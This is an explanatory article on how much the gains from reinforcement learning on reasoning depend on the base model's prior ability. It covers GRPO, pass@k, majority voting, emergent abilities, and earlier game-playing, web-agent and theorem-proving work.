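# How far gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning depend on strong pretrained models

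## Why reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. The result is called a base model. Since 2024, developers have put much of their effort into a later stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model writes out solutions to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first prominent models trained this way.

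Reinforcement learning on reasoning amplifies successes that already occur, so it has nothing to amplify if the model never reaches a right answer. Researchers still disagree about how strong a base model has to be, and about what "strong" means here, but understanding the mechanism behind the dispute takes only school mathematics.

### The stages on one problem

A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 70 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 2. How many bags does she fill? The answer is 13.

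In pretraining, the model is trained only to predict how text such as recipes, forum posts and worked exercises continues. Given the baker problem, a base model may continue with a solution or with another exercise about a florist, because either could follow such a paragraph on the web. A continuation such as "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 70 = 26, 26 ÷ 2 = 13" is a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its own earlier steps, so for the final division it only has to halve the 26 it has already written.

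Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to improve on this. A person or another model writes out the three calculations, and further training raises the probability of those tokens. This can work even on a problem the model would never have solved, because the solution comes from outside the model.

Self-training needs the correct final answer to each problem, but not a worked solution. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write solutions to thousands of questions, kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then repeated the loop, using the improved model to write new solutions. For the baker problem, the loop keeps any solution that ends in 13 and discards the rest. If every solution to a problem fails, that problem adds nothing to the training set.

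Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also starts from the model's own attempts. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, describes sampling several answers to each of several questions, adjusting the model toward the correct ones, and then repeating the process with the same questions. For math problems, a small program extracts the final number, compares it with the correct answer and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For programming problems, automatic tests check the code. Neither method grades the reasoning that led to the answer. The main difference from self-training is that the model also learns from failed attempts, which training makes less likely.

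### One step of GRPO

Reinforcement learning on reasoning commonly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older method trains a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how good an attempt is. GRPO drops that network and compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Shao and colleagues drew 64 attempts per question and scored them with a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes using 16 attempts per question and a rule-based check, which is closer to current practice.

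In one training step on the baker problem, the model writes G = 16 solutions, called rollouts, which differ because sampling is random. Suppose 4 of them end in 13, while the others stop at 26 or go wrong earlier. The scores are then four 1s and twelve 0s, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation to get the solution's advantage, which is +1.73 for a correct solution and −0.58 for a wrong one. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages, with a limit on how far a single update can go. Because every token in a solution gets the same advantage, a solution that computes 96 and 26 correctly but omits the division loses probability on its correct steps as well.

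A correct attempt gets more weight when successes are rarer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives this weight as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct attempts, so a single success among 16 attempts gets a weight of 3.87, against 0.26 for each of the 15 failures. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the standard deviation of a group's rewards scales its entire update. For k correct attempts out of G, this standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. When G = 16, it is 0.5 if half the attempts are correct and 0.24 if only one is. One correct attempt therefore yields about half of the largest possible signal, compared with zero when no attempt is correct.

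Group Relative Policy Optimization subtracts the average reward for a group of attempts from each attempt's reward. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so the subtraction leaves nothing to learn from. The same happens when all 16 succeed and the average is 1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the general result that only problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail contribute to learning.

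Let p be the success rate, the probability that one sampled attempt at a given problem is correct. All G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and all succeed with probability p^G. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, add the two to get the chance of a useless group. The chance of an informative one is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With 16 attempts per group (G = 16) and a 10% chance that each is correct (p = 0.1), about 81% of groups are informative, practically all because they contain at least one correct attempt. At p = 0.01 the share is 15%. At p = 0.0001 it is 0.16%, or about one group in 625, and the model writes an average of 10,000 solutions for each correct one. Learning is impossible only when p is zero, but a very low p makes the amount of sampling a barrier. At p = 0.0001, a group of 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of containing at least one success.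 *DeepSeek-R1* describes solutions of up to 32,768 tokens in the earlier part of training, so a group of that size could require more than 300 million tokens for one update on one problem.

The recipe in *DAPO* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards the useless groups, those that are entirely right or entirely wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this filter to the recipe's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The filter saves computation but doesn't help the model learn from hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that problems with a low success rate will mostly drop out of the batch, and that training drifts toward those of middling difficulty.

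In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never produced a correct path. They tried a plain variant of GRPO and three methods meant to cope better with scarce rewards, and all four finished with no successes. One of the three assigns credit to each intermediate step by completing the solution from that point many times, but if no completion succeeds, the step scores are zero as well. On graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods worked. This contrast is what the formula predicts, though it comes from one small model on one artificial puzzle, and adding suitable easier puzzles to the model's training set did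 enable it to solve the harder ones.

### How gradual progress comes to look like a threshold

The baker problem takes three steps. If a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem in one attempt out of eight. In that case, 88% of its groups of 16 attempts are informative, so reinforcement learning can start at once.

On a 20-step problem, the same model gets every step right with probability 0.5^20, about one in a million. The table shows how this probability changes as pretraining raises the accuracy per step.

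| Accuracy per step | Success rate over 20 steps | Informative groups, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,050,000 | 0.0015% |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 | 0.06% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | 17% |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 87% |

The left column rises evenly, while the right column stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. Anyone who tried reinforcement learning on such problems at 60% would probably conclude that it does not work, but at 90% the same method would look like a breakthrough. The run in *DeepSeek-R1* that started directly from a base model had 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. At a success rate of one in a million, a run of that length would contain about five correct solutions.

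A capability threshold is the level a base model must reach on a task before reinforcement learning improves it noticeably. This threshold depends on both the model and the task. The model with 50% accuracy per step solves the baker problem often enough for reinforcement learning to help, but it solves the longer problem too rarely.

Real solutions are more complicated than the table because their steps are not independent. A model may notice a mistake and fix it, or misread the question at the start and make every later step useless. Training sets also mix easy and hard problems, so some groups become informative long before others, and what the model learns on the easy problems can help with the hard ones. The *DAPO* run started near 0% on AIME and reached 50% after training on a separate set of 17,000 problems, many of them presumably easier. A score near zero on one hard test is therefore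 weak evidence that training cannot begin.

### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether training can begin, because a success rate of one in a thousand looks almost the same as zero. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested OpenAI's early model for writing programs, Codex, made pass@k a standard measure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. In three example problems from the paper, Codex's pass@1 is 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 36%. With 100 attempts at each, Codex is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so average pass@100 is 80%. On the full set of 164 problems,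 the largest Codex model solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of k of the n attempts includes at least one correct attempt. Suppose 2 of 16 attempts at the baker problem reach the correct answer, 13. Pass@1 is then 2/16, or 12.5%. Of the 1,820 ways to choose 4 attempts from the 16, 1,001 include no correct attempt, so pass@4 is 819/1,820, or 45%.

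The probability that a GRPO group of 16 samples contains at least one success is pass@16. At the start, reinforcement learning depends on pass@k, with k equal to the group size, while a user who asks once cares about pass@1. Two base models with almost the same pass@1 can differ a good deal in pass@k. Theoretical papers use the term "coverage" for how much probability a model gives to good answers, which determines how many samples it takes to find one.

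### Right answers for wrong reasons

A solution can reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, a possibility we have ignored so far. If the question were "Does the baker fill more than 10 bags?", a solution that wrongly adds 12 and 8 to get 20, notes that 20 is more than 10 and answers yes would earn the full reward.

A model that reasons validly in 1% of its attempts and guesses blindly in the rest succeeds in 50.5% of its attempts at yes/no questions. Nearly every group of 16 is informative by the formula, and the signal is close to its maximum, yet only about 2% of the rewarded solutions contain valid reasoning. When the answer is "yes", the update mostly makes the model more likely to say "yes" to that question and to repeat whatever text came before it. A lower success rate can be more useful. If the answer is instead a whole number from 0 to 999, as on AIME, the same model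 succeeds in only 1.1% of its attempts, but about 91% of those successes contain valid reasoning.

Zelikman and colleagues, who ran into this problem with self-training, cautioned that the first round works only if the model starts above chance, and that questions with two possible answers yield many poor explanations. Luo and colleagues likewise observed models reaching correct multiple-choice answers through flawed reasoning. Therefore, only the part of the success rate p that comes from working the problem out matters, but checking the final answer cannot separate that part from luck. Luck contributes less to p when answers are hard to guess.

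### What the dependence leaves open

Lambert notes that, by several accounts, reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests that models first had to reach a certain level of ability. It is much less clear which properties the base model needs. A larger network would make each step more accurate, but pretraining on more worked mathematics might do so too, and easier problems would raise the success rate without any change to the model.

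If the same amount of reinforcement learning produces larger gains on a better base model, a training method introduced after years of progress in pretraining should produce a larger jump than it would have earlier. The table above makes that plausible. But the p^G term in the formula has the opposite effect. On problems a model already solves nearly every time, the results within almost every group are again all the same, this time all correct, so a late method has little left to improve without harder problems.

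## Before 2022: game-playing systems, web agents and the first maths verifiers

Before language models, the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came from board games. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games because nobody had found good hand-written rules for judging Go positions. This imitation played roughly the same role as pretraining does for a language model, giving AlphaGo sensible moves before it began to learn from winning and losing. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games and learned entirely from self-play (games against itself).

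Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero started with random parameters and was given only the rules. Before each move, it simulated many continuations, favouring moves that its neural network rated highly and that it had rarely tried. After each game, training shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search had favoured, and its estimate of who was winning towards the actual result.

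AlphaZero needed four hours of training to overtake the chess program Stockfish, less than two to overtake the shogi program Elmo, and eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol at Go. In matches of 100 games, the fully trained system won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, and it beat Elmo by 90 to 8 with two draws. It reached this level without human games, although the short training times depended on 5,000 specialised processors generating games.

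### Why self-play always produces a signal

A beginner who played chess only against Stockfish, and was rewarded only for winning, would lose every game and have nothing to learn from. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is exactly as good as the learner. Every game that isn't drawn has a winner and a loser, so it contains moves to encourage and moves to discourage. This is true at the start of training, when both sides move at random, and later, when both play better than any human. In the earlier formula, the success rate p stays near one half throughout, where almost every group of attempts is informative.

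AlphaGo Zero enforced this balance with a rule. The best version so far generated the training games, and a new version replaced it only after winning 55% of the games between them. Silver and colleagues dropped the rule for AlphaZero and always used the latest network, which is necessarily an equal opponent for itself.

The difficulty of a word problem or a flight booking is fixed, whereas a self-play opponent is weak when the learner is weak. A learner that starts out too weak may therefore never solve the problem or complete the booking.

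### Reinforcement learning on web pages

Even so, AlphaGo's success encouraged the belief that learning from reward could lead to general intelligence if researchers supplied enough different tasks. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a software platform that let a program see a computer's screen and operate its keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a thousand environments, including games and browser tasks, and set the goal of a single agent (a program that acts in an environment) that could quickly master unfamiliar environments. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that the platform's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that applied experience from many domains to new problems. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016) suggested that environments and computation were becoming strategically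 more important than fixed datasets.

In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict unlabelled data was the bulk of the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He argued that a reward occasionally supplies a few bits of information, while predicting the missing parts of an input supplies far more.

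OpenAI also recognised in its announcement that agents lacked prior knowledge. It described the usual method as letting an untrained agent "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials until some of its actions earned a reward. But OpenAI expected agents to gain the missing knowledge by practising on a wide range of Universe tasks, whereas language models later gained it by predicting text.

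The first results depended on how easily an untrained agent could earn a reward by chance. In the video game Pong, where even a poor player occasionally wins a point, an agent learned within an hour to win by 17 points in a game to 21. Humans playing the same fast version lost by 11. Reinforcement learning also worked on racing games. It failed on some browser tasks because the agent did not find actions that earned a reward, although an agent that imitated recorded human demonstrations could solve them.

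An untrained web agent may almost never complete a task by chance, which *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) describes as a notable problem. If a booking form needs five correct actions in a row and a random action is right one time in a hundred, the agent succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so tens of millions of trials would probably contain no success. The common remedy was to train the agent on demonstrations first.

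The browser tasks grew into World of Bits, a research platform for web agents. For *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues paid online workers to write questions and record themselves answering them on real websites. Agents trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning completed a range of the tasks but still performed much worse than humans, according to a passage from the paper quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

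Andrej Karpathy, who led this work at OpenAI, later concluded that it had come "way too early". In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that an agent pressing keys and clicking at random gets too little reward to learn from, however much computation it uses. He thought the missing ingredient was the power of representation, meaning a network that already encodes a good deal about what it is looking at. Developers now build computer-using agents on top of large language models, and Karpathy thinks the language model has to come first. A developer of OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent told an interviewer that the computer-use part of the project was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

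Karpathy's account fits the failures on the browser tasks, but it is a participant's judgement in hindsight, and there is at least one counterexample. The agent in *Learning to Navigate the Web* reached a 100% success rate on several difficult World of Bits tasks without human demonstrations or language-model pretraining. Its developers generated smaller practice instructions so that it could earn rewards early on. For filling in forms, then, easier exercises could replace prior knowledge. Nobody showed that this would work for the open-ended office tasks Karpathy had in mind, where someone would have to design a suitable series of progressively harder exercises for each kind of work.

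In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees with Karpathy and adds that capabilities tend to arrive quickly, with little extra work, once the groundwork exists. He also says that a focused early effort can get well beyond the baseline before it stalls, as the Atari and Universe projects did.

### Proving theorems with a pretrained model

Formal mathematics was one of the first fields in which researchers trained a pretrained language model on its own successful attempts. A formal proof is written in a strict language, so a small program can check every step and reliably determine whether the proof is correct, just as a program can determine who won a game of Go.

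*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a prover for Metamath, a formal language with a library of about 38,000 proofs. GPT-f works backwards from the statement it is trying to prove. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, it can propose 4 + 1 as an intermediate expression, which leaves two simpler goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. A mechanical procedure would have trouble finding the 4 + 1, and Polu and Sutskever hoped a language model could suggest such terms. For each goal, GPT-f sampled 32 possible steps, kept the valid ones and continued from the most promising.

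Polu and Sutskever trained all their models on human proofs but varied the pretraining. The table gives the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each model proved with four searches per theorem.

| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| Web text | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Web text, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Web text, then mathematics and code | 34.8% | 42.6% |

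Pretraining mattered more than size in this comparison. The small model with mathematical pretraining proved more theorems than the large model with none, although the large one had more than four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Full pretraining also helped the large model more, adding 11 percentage points to its score, compared with 6 for the small model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same pretraining scored 42.4%, no better than the large one. Polu and Sutskever suspected that the limited number of training proofs was one reason.

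The researchers then trained the models on their own proofs. In each round, a model searched for proofs of theorems in the training set, the checker confirmed the successful ones, and the researchers retrained the model on these and the human proofs. The model also learned to predict which goals it would prove, which allowed it to learn from failed branches of a search. After two rounds, the 160-million-parameter model's success rate had risen from 34.8% to 40.7%, and the 700-million-parameter model's from 42.6% to 47.2%. With more searching, the larger model proved 56.2% of the theorems in a separate test set, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system.

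The stronger starting model gained slightly less than the weaker one, under 5 points against nearly 6. Without the prediction of provable goals, the gap was wider, at 0.6 points against 3.5. These results count against the idea that the same training helps a better base model more. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from two models and two rounds, and both models started far above the level at which successes are too rare to learn from.

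Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, looked for a substitute for self-play in theorem proving, where a prover facing a theorem that is too hard has no obvious way to generate an easier one for practice. They argued that self-play mainly helps by supplying problems of rising difficulty, and that a varied set of statements could do the same, even without proofs. Their method, expert iteration, alternates between searching for proofs and retraining on those found, much as STaR would soon do with written solutions.

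In one experiment, researchers generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty and gave a 774-million-parameter model proofs of only 100 other, easy ones. The model had already been pretrained on web text and mathematics and fine-tuned on human proofs. Through repeated rounds of search and training, it proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level. A control version that kept searching without retraining proved none of them. Training on solved problems therefore helped the model solve some new ones. However, each round allowed only one search per statement, so the result does not rule out that the control could have found those proofs with much heavier sampling.

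Polu and colleagues also translated 327 textbook and competition problems into the formal language Lean. The model eventually proved only 100, which they took as a sign that the set had gaps in difficulty. Adding these problems and the inequalities to its training still helped on competition problems it had never seen. After expert iteration, its success rate on the test set was 29.6% with one attempt, up from 25.9%, and 36.6% with 64 attempts, up from 33.6%.

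They also reported that larger models consistently did better with one attempt, but each attempt took more computation, and many attempts from a smaller model often gave a better result for the same total computation. These findings came from a narrow range of problems. The model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps, and a full run of expert iteration took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one high-end graphics processor.

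### Choosing among many solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 3, 6, 12 and 175 billion parameters, on written solutions. Larger models did better, but extending the trend suggested that a score of 80% would require 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model had.

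"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" describes a method that uses two models, a generator to write solutions and a verifier to check them. After brief fine-tuning, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned from these to predict whether a solution had reached the right answer. On a new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter version slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier, a gain equivalent to making the model about 30 times larger.

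The verifier's judgements never change the generator, so this is not reinforcement learning. But the method depends on the generator in a similar way, since the verifier cannot pick a correct solution that is not among the 100. Cobbe and colleagues therefore stressed the generator's coverage and stopped fine-tuning it after two passes through the data. Longer fine-tuning kept raising the 6-billion-parameter model's pass@1, but its pass@100 peaked within a few passes and then fell because its solutions had become too alike.

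The ability to write solutions also mattered more than the ability to judge them, since a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. With the 6-billion-parameter models, the score rose until there were about 400 sampled solutions per problem and then declined, probably because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier could rate as correct.

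With few training problems, verifiers did no better than fine-tuning, apparently because they memorised the answers before they learned to recognise sound reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to start outperforming fine-tuning.

Writing out intermediate steps had one of the largest effects in the study, separate from the effects of model size and the verifier. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model to state only the final answer, it solved 5.2% of the problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps first.

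## 2022: step-by-step prompting and majority voting help only large models

The models in the GSM8K study learned to write out steps by training on thousands of written solutions. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which places a few worked examples before the question, can produce the same behaviour without further training.

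"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" gives an example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. With standard prompting, the example includes only the answer, 11. With chain-of-thought prompting, it first explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then gets a new question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the answer-only example, the model answers 27. After the worked example, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, and it is only continuing the pattern in its prompt.

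Wei and colleagues tried both kinds of prompt on several families of models, using eight examples for most of the maths tests. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved. LaMDA, UL2 and PaLM are Google models, and the GPT-3 models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
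| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that step-by-step prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters and that it makes most models below 10 billion worse. The 100 billion figure is rough. PaLM's score had already tripled at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA gained little at 68 billion, and they tested no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion. Smaller models also gained on easier tasks. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 55% to 75% at judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible.

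### What the small models got wrong

The small models wrote out steps, but these were "fluent but illogical". Some models repeated themselves or never reached a final answer. Small models also failed at toy tasks, such as joining the last letters of two words, which only required repeating the steps of the examples with new letters.

To see how size helped, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. In 20 of them the model had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out a step. When given a problem about how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire, it multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter version converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8. The larger model fixed a substantial share of the errors of every type.

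Small models struggled partly because they made arithmetic errors. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to redo the arithmetic in UL2's solutions, UL2's score on MAWPS, a set of easier word problems, rose from 19% to 43%. On GSM8K it rose only from 4.4% to 6.9%, presumably because those problems are harder to set up. Reaching the threshold therefore seems to require several skills, and a model can have some of them without the others.

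To benefit from step-by-step prompting, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA needed correct intermediate results to build on. Producing more text was not enough. The model scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before its answer and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer, about the same as with no reasoning. A model that usually gets intermediate results wrong can do worse by writing them out first, because its answer then follows from a mistake.

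### Taking a vote

A model that writes out its reasoning can reach different answers on different attempts. Self-consistency, the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), uses this variation by sampling many chains of thought for the same question and returning the most common final answer. It needs no training or verifier.

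In one example from Wang and colleagues, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When PaLM always picked the most probable next token, it computed 60 − 20 and answered 40. Two of its sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions are more likely than incorrect ones to agree on the answer, even when their steps differ.

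With 40 samples per question, voting raised the GSM8K score of UL2, the smallest of the four main models tested, from 4.1% to 7.3%. It raised the score of PaLM, the largest, from 56.5% to 74.4%. PaLM gained about 18 percentage points and UL2 about 3, although UL2's gain was larger relative to its starting score. Voting barely changed UL2's scores on two other tasks. Its score rose from 50.4% to 50.5% on tracking whether a coin was still heads up after several flips, and stayed at 0% on joining the last letters of four words.

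To see why voting needs a competent model, suppose a question has two possible answers and each vote is independent. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Number of votes | Each vote right 60% of the time | Each vote right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% |

For example, if each vote is right 60% of the time, all three votes are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer, so it doesn't help when the model is right exactly 50% of the time, which fits UL2's result on the coin task.

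Yet the accuracy of LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, rose from 17.1% to 27.7% on GSM8K despite starting far below 50%. This can happen because the wrong votes are split among many different answers. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer to the baker problem, 13, in 30% of its attempts. It skips the final division and answers 26 in 15%, leaves out the sold rolls and answers 48 in 10%, and spreads the remaining 45% over other numbers, none with more than 5%. Out of 40 votes, the correct answer gets 12 on average, 26 gets 6 and 48 gets 4. The correct answer wins roughly nine times out of ten, even though most attempts are wrong. But if the model skipped the division in 35% of its attempts, 26 would usually win, and more votes would make that outcome more likely.

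Voting thus requires a more accurate model than reinforcement learning does. If the baker model reached 13 in only 2% of its attempts, the correct answer would almost never win a vote. Yet 28% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success that training could reinforce. A base model that gains nothing from voting on a task may therefore still be strong enough to improve through reinforcement learning on it.

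Even in 2022, size alone did not determine how well a model solved math problems. Wang and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models that they listed at 175 billion parameters each. With chain-of-thought prompting alone, the older one solved 14.6% of GSM8K and the newer one 60.1%. The difference probably comes from their training.

### Are the thresholds real?

Chain-of-thought prompting became a standard example in a wider debate about emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones.

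*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most such jumps come from how researchers score answers. If only a perfect answer counts, accuracy behaves like the success rate in the earlier table of 20-step problems. For a five-digit answer, raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the share of perfect answers from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of correct digits rises evenly from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5.

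Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits, the jump in accuracy became a smooth slope. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

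This explanation does not remove the threshold for reinforcement learning, because a reward for a correct final answer is also an all-or-nothing metric. A model that gets most steps right but almost never all of them still produces groups of attempts that all receive the same failing score. The threshold would be predictable, however. Developers could sample thousands of attempts, measure a success rate too small for an ordinary test to detect, and estimate how much better the next base model must be. They could also lower the threshold by sampling more attempts or starting with shorter problems.

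Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a different account. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they cannot separate the effect of size from luck. At each of several sizes, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small networks, identical except for their random starting points, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually, but the most common result jumped once successes became the majority. The first successes appeared in networks with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer, at sizes well below those at which most networks succeeded.

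The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, which is evidence against the view that scoring alone creates the jumps. They found a similar split in Alibaba's Qwen language models. They reset the last layer of two models and trained each model 80 times on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When 10% of the mix was MMLU questions, some runs of the half-billion-parameter model learned to give valid answers and others scored near zero, while every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned. Once the share of questions exceeded 20%, every run of the smaller model learned too, so adding relevant data had a similar effect to using the larger model. However, the models mainly had to learn the answer format, which is much simpler than mathematical reasoning.

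*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds a possible mechanism. In models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained from ten random starting points per size, abilities appeared suddenly and at random moments in training, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for the task.

If reasoning behaves this way, a failed attempt at reinforcement learning on one base model is weak evidence that the model was too small, since another model with the same size and data might have acquired the missing skill. Drawing more samples might not help, because a model without the skill could have a success rate close to zero. The two accounts can be true of different tasks, and neither supports a fixed number of parameters below which training must fail.

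### How small a model now benefits

The 100-billion-parameter threshold applied to prompting, not to written reasoning in general. Eight worked examples in a prompt made the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 worse at GSM8K, but a year earlier Cobbe and colleagues had gotten a large benefit from written steps by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model of about the same size.

Today's small models are also far better than those of 2022. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, and they trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes). PaLM, with 67 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, had reached 56.9% with prompting in 2022. Since 26 bytes can hardly contain much mathematics, nearly all of the ability must have been in the model beforehand.

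*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the fall in the required model size to a better understanding of the methods and to fine-tuning models for chains of thought. Much smaller models can also learn to reason through distillation, which trains them on a large model's output. For example, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters acquired their "thinking" mode, in which they reason before answering, from the family's largest models.

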